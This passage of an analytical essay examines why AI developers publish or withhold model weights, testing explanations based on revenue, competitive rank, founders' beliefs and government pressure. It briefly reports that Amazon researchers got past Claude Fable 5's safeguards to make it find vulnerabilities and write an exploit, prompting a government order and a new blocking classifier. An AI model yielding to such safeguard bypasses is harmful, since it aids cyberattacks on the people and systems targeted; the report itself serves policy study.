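where *K* is the computing power the company spends on using the model, *L* is the computing power outsiders spend on it, and *ψ* (psi) and *φ* (phi) are the improvement that comes from each unit.

A closed model earns fees, which grow with its lead over the best free alternative. Habibi showed that when this lead is below a threshold, a range called the "open source window", a company does better by opening its model. Above the threshold, the fees are worth more than the outside help that opening the model would bring. A company can open a closed model later, when free models have caught up, but it cannot take back a release. xAI seems to wait in this way, publishing its Grok models once they are old.

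The window closes if outsiders contribute too little. Habibi tested whether they respond to a release by comparing the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 other programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, before and after Meta gave researchers the first LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method. Habibi makes no strong causal claim, because so much else was happening in AI that spring. The increase also does not prove that Meta's products benefited.

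The theory also implies that mid-sized owners of AI-compatible products have the strongest motive for openness, because small companies need the fees and a company that owned most such products would gain little from outside help. It further implies that a company far ahead profits when the open community is weak, since that community improves its free competitors. The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights fits this only partly, because Anthropic and OpenAI then had the two highest-ranked models but only OpenAI signed.

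### How far behind open models are

A developer loses less by publishing a leading model if others would soon have released an equally good open one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

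The size of the gap depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored the closed model in at least 5% of those runs. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap was six months. Epoch AI warns that even its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers do not release everything they have.

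Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. He counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

| Open model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
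| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

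Open models are further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A developer that published the weights of the best model would therefore give up a lead of roughly three to six months over free models. That lead can be worth a great deal to a company with as much revenue as Anthropic, though many of its customers would probably not leave at once even if the weights were free.

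### Two tiers as the main prediction

A developer can have a leading model and a trailing one at the same time. The rank explanation predicts that it will sell access to the leading model and publish the weights of one that is no better than what others already give away. Five of the nine developers compared earlier now follow some version of this two-tier release.

The published models' scores fit the prediction well. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, scored 140.79 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150.00. Eleven days before gpt-oss, Alibaba had published a Qwen3 model that scored 145.81. The error ranges overlap, but gpt-oss was probably weaker than a model people could already download. Amazon also published a model, Ergo, that was weaker than one already available, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

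Amazon's rank does less to explain why it opened a model at all. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the industry analyst firm RedMonk, quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon released Ergo, an open model, a year later. Its closed Nova models had not led the field either, so Amazon was already behind before it opened a model.

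A developer can also create two tiers from one model by selling access first and publishing the weights later. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American ones have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. A two-week delay protects very few sales, but a hundred days is most of the time that open models need to catch up, so other open models have nearly matched the weights by the time the developer publishes them.

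Other explanations also predict two tiers. A company that cares only about revenue would publish the models that earn least, and a company worried about danger would publish the least dangerous ones, which are often the same models. The explanations predict different responses when a rival publishes a stronger model. If rank is what matters, the other developers should then publish better models, even if their own business and their view of the danger have not changed.

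### Google's models and its research papers

The revenue explanation fits Google only partly, and rank explains its two tiers more easily. In April 2026 Google published Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, while it sold access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the highest scorers on Epoch AI's index. According to RedMonk, Google produces Gemma by distilling Gemini, so the free model is smaller and has only some of the paid one's abilities. Google would also give up more than fees if it opened Gemini. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users.

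Google has never released the weights of a flagship Gemini model, even when it was plainly behind. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. If being behind were enough to make a firm open its models, Google would have been more open in those years. A developer that is behind can have reasons to keep its models closed, such as a search engine that needs a model competitors cannot copy.

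Google became more restrictive about research too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish papers. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company putting out "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

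Google DeepMind defended the changes. According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the newspaper's report, the company said that the process let researchers know early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both points can be true even if the most valuable papers are delayed. The number of papers is weak evidence of openness because the embargo applied to a particular kind of paper.

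Google is a difficult case for the rank explanation because it tightened its rules while much of the press and many investors saw it as behind. Supporters of the explanation can answer that a firm may rank differently in models and in research methods. Google trailed OpenAI in products but had an unusually strong research staff, and a published method mostly helps rivals that already have the chips to use it. A firm can win users by giving away a trailing model, but publishing a good idea mainly earns it admiration. Google was also catching up by then. In June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.72 on Epoch AI's index, almost level with the 147.27 of OpenAI's o3.

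That answer is plausible, and the length of the embargo supports it. Open models took three months on average to catch up in general ability, so a method withheld for six months would be less valuable to competitors by the time Google released it. But rank does not explain everything that reviewers blocked. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Those papers threatened Google's reputation or its relations with a rival more than any technical lead.

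### Strong models that stay open

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, is harder to explain this way. Mozilla reported that it was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, at 30% of the price. K3 ranked first in blind voting by developers on website code, and it scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. RedMonk judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which customers were paying for. Moonshot could surely have kept K3 private and sold access to it. Instead it published the weights, and it did the same with K3.1 Pro, which was even closer to the frontier.

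Defenders of the rank explanation reply that K3 was still behind, since it ranked below the four leading closed models. It also trailed by a wide margin on some kinds of work that businesses pay for. It came tenth on the Vals Index, which tests practical multi-step tasks, and lost clearly to Fable 5 on professional work graded by experts. Customers with the hardest problems buy the best model, and those with easier ones look for the lowest price, so a runner-up cannot charge much. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

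RedMonk's view of customers weakens this reply. RedMonk argues that customers care whether a model is good enough, and that open models passed that point in 2026, when they matched the closed models that had changed how programmers worked in late 2025. If so, K3 had real commercial value despite its rank. Moonshot did act as if it had something to protect, giving K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. We would expect this under the rank explanation from a developer moving closer to the front, though Moonshot may also have had reasons particular to Chinese companies.

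The larger problem is that almost every company is behind, since only one can be first, and several that were behind kept their models closed. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.73 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, slightly below the Qwen3 model that anyone could download. That September, Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max only through an API, although it scored no higher than that downloadable model. The scores are too uncertain to rank these three models with confidence, but neither closed model had the large lead that Habibi's theory would require.

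The reverse pattern, that firms which open their models are behind, is much stronger. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a mid-2026 analysis of 324 open models, found that the open model closest to the front was 2.2 months behind. K3.1 Pro, released later, was 64 days behind. Developers at the very front have not published the weights of their best models in this period. Being behind therefore looks close to necessary for opening a flagship model, but far from sufficient.

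### Measuring rank before the decision

Anyone who already knows whether a company opened its model can usually find a measure that ranks the company where this view predicts. A fair test has to fix the index beforehand and use only scores that were public before the announcement. Ideally, researchers would repeat the test with a second index, because Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis combine different benchmarks.

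The view also needs two distances: how far the developer's best model is below the best closed model, and how far it is above the best open one. These can lead to opposite predictions. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, the model was about 3 points below the leader on Epoch AI's index but at least 5 points above the open models then available. Based only on the gap to the leader, one would have expected Meta to publish the model, whereas Habibi's measure favours keeping it closed.

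Small differences should count as ties. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.1 a range of about 142 to 151, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. The test should also measure the work that customers pay for, since a company's models could be ordinary in general ability but excellent at coding. The specialised result proves very little if researchers choose that measure only after the general one has failed.

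Timing is harder to account for, because a company may decide on a release months before it happens and can see its own unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a score privately before any public model did. A company that looks behind may therefore expect to lead by the launch date, or may know that a rival is about to overtake it. Researchers can partly allow for this by checking the company's rank at several dates before the announcement. They should then count two cases as failures of the prediction: a company that falls behind and stays closed, as Google did, and a leader that publishes its best model.

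## The view that founders' beliefs decide

OpenAI and Anthropic both earn money mainly by selling access to leading models, but OpenAI has published the weights of weaker models and Anthropic has published none. Revenue and rank don't easily explain this difference, because the two companies are so alike on both. The belief explanation is that founders decide early how dangerous AI is and who should control it, and their companies keep acting on those opinions after the market has changed.

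Founders with enough votes can overrule investors who disagree with their beliefs. Those beliefs also attract employees who share them and end up in written policies, such as a safety framework or a promise to publish weights, which staff and outsiders can cite if the company strays. This makes the beliefs harder to abandon, since the company would lose staff and credibility if it dropped them.

In the strongest version of this view, founders' beliefs shape how a company makes money, because founders choose the business that the revenue explanation takes as given. Someone who thinks powerful models are too dangerous to hand out will probably start a company that sells access, while someone who worries more about a few companies controlling AI may try to earn money from services instead. If so, the link between selling access and keeping weights private partly results from the founders' beliefs.

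### How a founding idea can last

The general form of this claim comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who observed in his 1965 essay "Social Structure and Organizations" that organisations often still resemble those of the period in which their type first appeared. For example, the share of clerks and professionals in an industry's workforce still varied with the industry's age. He suggested that the original design may still work as well as any other, that tradition and vested interests may protect it, or that the organisation may face too little competition to be forced to change it. Later researchers called this pattern imprinting.

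AI developers compete fiercely, but a rich company can afford to act on an expensive preference for a while. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) put Anthropic's cash at $112 billion on 30 June 2026 and its short-term investments at $19 billion.

Changing a founder's model can also be harmful in itself. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley and reported in 2001 that employees left at higher rates after a company dropped its founders' way of managing people. An AI developer might likewise lose researchers if it abandoned the mission they joined for.

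Stinchcombe, though, wrote more about the conditions of a period than the opinions of individuals. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, when OpenAI was already far ahead, and all four have published weights. On his version of the idea, their shared position as latecomers may matter more than anything their founders believed. But the pattern is loose, since Moonshot kept its flagship models private until 2025. OpenAI is a clearer exception to imprinting. Its founders publicly promised openness in 2015, but they were soon qualifying the promise in private emails, and by 2020 the company was selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights.

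Shared beliefs among staff do not distinguish the companies well either. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 1,324 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

### Three founders' cases

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described two "nightmare scenarios" in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He had also covered both scenarios that January in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

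He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He wrote that openness is irrelevant to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services can use. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, since developers can hardly monitor a published model and cannot withdraw it.

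Amodei proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

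He opposed a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted the claim in the industry's open letter that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

These opinions explain Anthropic's security better than revenue does, because a foreign intelligence agency that secretly kept a copy of its model might not reduce its sales but would make what Amodei fears most more likely. They also give him a reason to keep his strongest models private, but they do not explain why Anthropic has never published an old one. Publishing a Claude model weaker than those anyone can already download would add little danger, and by Amodei's own account the model would be a public good. His statement gives no reason for withholding it.

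Mistral's three founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. When they released their first model in September 2023, they wrote that open models could provide "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly" and that development by a wide community was the best protection against censorship and bias. They feared that power would be concentrated in a few companies, whereas Amodei fears its concentration in authoritarian states. The same announcement promised proprietary models for paying customers, so their commitment to openness had a commercial exception from the start.

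Mistral's use of that exception has varied widely. It kept its first Large model private in February 2024 and Medium 3 private in 2025. That December, however, it published Large 3 under a licence that allowed commercial use, and Large 4 followed in 2026. The same founders ran the company throughout, so their belief may explain why Mistral keeps returning to open weights, but not when it departs from them.

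Elon Musk's case for openness grew out of his quarrel with OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015. In November 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he generally favoured publishing models, and complained that OpenAI had become "closed source for maximum profit". On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. Less than three weeks later xAI published Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, under a licence that let anyone use it commercially.

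The release was consistent with Musk's stated belief, but it also helped him in the dispute, since OpenAI's defenders could otherwise point out that his own company's model was private. xAI gave up little by releasing Grok-1, a raw model from October 2023 without the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Eleven days after the release, xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, and kept it private. xAI next published the weights of a flagship model in August 2025, when it released Grok 2.5, a month after launching Grok 4. The licence prohibited using Grok 2.5 to train other companies' models. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but xAI had not published it by December 2026.

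A belief that models should be open would predict the publication of current ones. What xAI did fits the rank explanation better.

### Votes that outlast a share sale

Beliefs last longer when nobody can remove the people who hold them. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell its shares on a stock exchange for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, describes how the company will keep control away from the new shareholders.

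Control of Anthropic will rest mainly on two single shares, neither of which entitles its holder to any money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Without that share, the founders could easily lose a vote. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company.

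*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and that doing so will not reduce their say over the special share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

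The trust protects any particular belief less than this may suggest. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* points out. Its four current trustees are the head of a global-health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust good for governing a company but not built for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

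Outside overseers have also failed before. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors had achieved the opposite of their aim, because Altman stayed while the board members and many of the researchers most concerned about safety left. Anthropic's founders run the company, so a clash between them and the trust is less likely for now, but they could still clash if they disagreed about safety.

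The founders' extra votes cannot explain Anthropic's posture so far, because the company kept its weights private for years without them. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. They may not have needed them while investors were making money from the decision to keep the weights private. The votes will matter if shareholders ever want something the founders oppose.

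They also leave the founders free to change their minds. In February 2026, with the same founders still in charge, Anthropic removed one of its best-known promises from its safety policy, a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, emphasises that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion that same month. The timing does not prove that money caused the change, since Anthropic might have concluded that pausing alone would achieve nothing. According to Mowshowitz, it also takes that position in the filing, where it treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do.

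### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares must list what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are poor evidence of what their leaders believe. They are better evidence of how safety and revenue are connected. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list is unusually long, at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

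According to the newsletter summary *The China Clause*, Anthropic describes its weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies and thieves. It also warns that rivals could use distillation to copy its models' abilities without their safety controls and sell the result for less. The same defences would reduce both the danger and the lost sales, so heavy spending on security could come from concern about either.

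Kedrosky reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, mostly through the API. Publishing the weights of a strong Claude model would put that revenue at risk.

Anthropic also acknowledges a conflict between commercial success and safety. Mills writes that its success depends largely on having the best models, and the company admits that their abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. A company has reason to do that with investors and to emphasise its principles with regulators and recruits, so what it tells one audience is an uncertain guide to what it would do.

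### Belief or business

The main objection to the belief explanation is that founders' beliefs so often match their companies' interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that in July 2026, after Anthropic declined to sign the industry's letter on open weights, critics accused it of using safety to defend its business. They included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks later called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that Anthropic was also inconsistent, because it had made the letter's case on its own behalf in June,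 when the government forced its best model offline.

All three of Amodei's measures would probably help Anthropic. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its models from imitation. Mandatory tests would be hardest on developers that publish the weights of strong models, because users can remove whatever safeguards the developer added to pass them.

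Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote, "that has never been my goal". According to Kahn, Amodei added in August that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

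The reply is partly convincing. Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have sent some American customers to Anthropic. But it is easy to oppose a ban in public, especially when critics accuse you of wanting one. The exemptions address the complaint for startups, but do less for Meta or Moonshot, whose strongest open models would still have to pass the tests.

A founder's belief can be sincere even when it matches their business interest. Founders may choose a business that suits their opinions, but people also tend to adopt opinions that suit their business. Because belief and interest match in both cases, the useful evidence comes from before the business existed or from times when the two conflicted.

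### Early statements and costly acts

Amodei's concern about danger passes the first test. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing accidents with AI systems, five years before Anthropic existed. In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, Anthropic trained its first Claude model and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up a chance to be first in a very large market. That decision is good evidence that Anthropic's founders took the danger seriously, but it was about whether to release a model at all and had little to do with open weights.

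The clearest recent case of a costly act is Anthropic's dispute with the US military. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company refused to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose", which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal court upheld the designation in September. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could drive away customers whatever the courts decide.

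Anthropic could afford the refusal. Kahn reports that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. But nobody could have been sure of that in February, so the company took a serious commercial risk. The case shows that its founders will sometimes give up money over who may use their models and for what. It is weaker evidence about their decisions on model weights, where their beliefs have rarely conflicted with revenue.

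For each developer there is at least one choice on which belief and revenue point in different directions:

| Developer | What the stated belief favours | What revenue favours | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusing some military uses | Accepting the Pentagon's terms | Refused |
| Anthropic | Publishing old, harmless models | Keeping them private, if they still compete with paid ones | Published none |
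| Mistral | Publishing its best models | Selling access to them | Withheld some, published others |
| xAI | Publishing its current models | Selling access to them | Published only old ones |

Belief clearly prevailed only in the first row. Revenue prevailed at xAI, and Mistral's record is mixed. Anthropic's old models are harder to judge. They probably earn little by now, but publishing them would take some effort, and the company may see no reason to do it. It may also have objections to open weights that Amodei did not mention in July.

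Founders' beliefs are least able to explain sudden changes in policy. Meta should be one of the best cases for this explanation, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and nobody can overrule him. Yet he was in charge for both of the company's reversals in 2026. He defended his approach to AI in a long essay that August, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has defended openness in interviews. An essay published alongside a change of policy may reflect a change of belief, or it may justify a decision made for other reasons. Telling which would require knowing what the founder thought before the company's circumstances changed.

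## The view that governments decide, as regulators and as customers

Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta protects him from its other shareholders, but not from the US government. A government can forbid a release, order a developer to switch off a model, or buy so much from a company that the company adapts to the government's wishes. On this view, revenue, rank and founders' beliefs matter only within limits that governments set.

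This view combines two claims that need separate tests. The pressure claim is that laws, orders, threats and official encouragement push developers towards more or less openness and security. If it is right, developers should change their postures soon after an official act, in the direction officials wanted. The contract claim is that developers adapt to government customers, especially armed forces and intelligence agencies. If it is right, developers with similar contracts should have similar postures. Both claims are easier to test in the United States and Europe than in China, where state policy and a chip shortage affect developers at the same time.

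### Official encouragement

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), its strategy for winning what it called the AI race. The plan has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It argues that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values", which could become global standards in business and research and so have "geostrategic value" (quoted in FedScoop, 2025). According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the support was unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

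Under the AI Action Plan, officials gave developers no orders and let each decide whether and how to release a model. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes milder measures, such as having federal agencies work with universities and other researchers to develop, adopt and evaluate AI.

The plan cannot have prompted OpenAI's decision to release an open model. OpenAI published gpt-oss thirteen days after the plan came out, but Sam Altman had announced in March that the company would release such a model within months. The plan also did not persuade developers to open their best models, and nine months later Meta launched Muse Spark as an access model.

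American developers published more open models afterwards, including Gemma 4, Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo, which is some evidence for the pressure claim. Meta and Amazon both advertised their models as American, so the administration may have given them a patriotic selling point. But in December 2026 the best open model was still Chinese, so the administration did not have the leading American open models it wanted.

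### Eighteen days of export controls

In June 2026 the government used compulsion instead of encouragement. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

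American citizens could still have used the models legally. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Export controls usually restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, such as advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of those laws to the mere use of an AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they also needed a way to check nationality.

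Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had raised the concern after its researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about the finding. David Sacks said that before issuing the order, the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined.

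Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, the government withdrew a closed American model worldwide while anyone could still get the same help, at least for this task, from a Chinese one.

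The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. It had already let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than a hundred of them according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic changed several things:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.
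- It promised officials earlier access to new models with important national-security abilities, so that they could test both the models and the safeguards.
- It promised to tell the government quickly about serious ways round its safeguards.
- It offered staff and computing power for joint research.

This episode is the best evidence for the pressure claim. An official order changed what customers could use within hours, and Anthropic gave the government more access within weeks. Some of that access was not new, since Anthropic had been working with US officials on testing for nearly two years. Pressure made Anthropic more open to the government, but the public gained no access to weights or training methods, and ordinary users got a model that refused slightly more often.

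The order also does little to explain why developers differ. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so two companies under the same kind of pressure kept different policies on open weights.

Orders like this could make open weights, which no government can recall, more attractive to customers, particularly foreign ones. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and the French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to support Mistral. But Mistral had returned to open weights six months before the order, so the order didn't cause that decision.

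### The argument over Chinese models

A month after the order, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The industry responded with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Jensen Huang shared. On 24 July it had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Palantir. That day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the three biggest names missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google soon signed, but Anthropic never did. The letter later passed 200 signatories.

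The signatories did not mention China. They accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers apply to their own models, from unlawful copying of closed ones.

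The letter shows companies trying to influence the government at least as clearly as it shows the government influencing them. Meta signed it while its own newest model was closed, so signing was compatible with either an open or a closed posture. The letter suggests that companies took the threat of restrictions seriously, although Nvidia and the cloud companies had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions anyway.

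A ban could have pushed American developers towards either closed or open models. Habibi's theory implies that a company has less reason to open a model as its lead over the best free alternative grows. By December 2026 the best American open model was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. A ban would therefore have nearly doubled the lead of closed American models over anything their domestic customers could legally download, which favours keeping models closed. But an American company with a decent open model would also have gained the customers who could no longer use Kimi or Qwen, giving it a reason to release one. Supporters of the pressure claim would have to choose between these predictions before seeing what happened.

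### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act rewards openness by exempting open-source models from some of the documentation and disclosure duties it places on companies that supply general-purpose models. According to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer that charges money for its model cannot use the exemption.

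Qiu and colleagues studied how such a rule would affect a profit-seeking developer. Their developer chooses a level of openness, *ω* (omega), from 0 for fully closed to 1 for fully open. The regulator sets a threshold, *θ* (theta), and a developer below it pays a compliance cost, *p*. The developer's profit is

(*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)) × *α₁* − *α₀ω* − *cα₁*(1 − *ω*) − *p*

where the last term applies only if *ω* is below *θ*. The model's quality is *α₀* when the developer finishes it and *α₁* after a customer has adapted it. The developer's share of the revenue is *δ* (delta) if the model is closed, and *ε* (epsilon) stands for gains such as reputation if it is open. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with both quality and openness. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, which falls as more of them run it themselves.

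An invented example shows how the exemption affects weak and strong models. Suppose that *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.3, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.6. Qiu and colleagues also have a formula for how much the customer improves the model, which gives these profits before any compliance cost:

| Quality when finished | Profit if almost closed | Profit at the threshold | Compliance cost needed to make the developer open up |
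|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.58 |

The developer of the weakest model would open it even without the exemption, because it gains more from the customer's improvements than it loses in fees. The exemption can change the decision about the middling model if compliance is expensive enough. It would change the decision about the strongest model only if compliance cost more than the developer's entire profit from staying closed, and then the developer would do better to withdraw the model from the market.

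An exemption therefore matters most for models of intermediate quality. The result for strong models depends partly on the plausible but unmeasured assumption that opening a better model costs more. Qiu and colleagues also note that their theory matches the practice of companies such as Google, which open weaker models and keep stronger ones closed. The explanations based on revenue and rank predict the same pattern without any regulation, so the match does not show that European law caused it.

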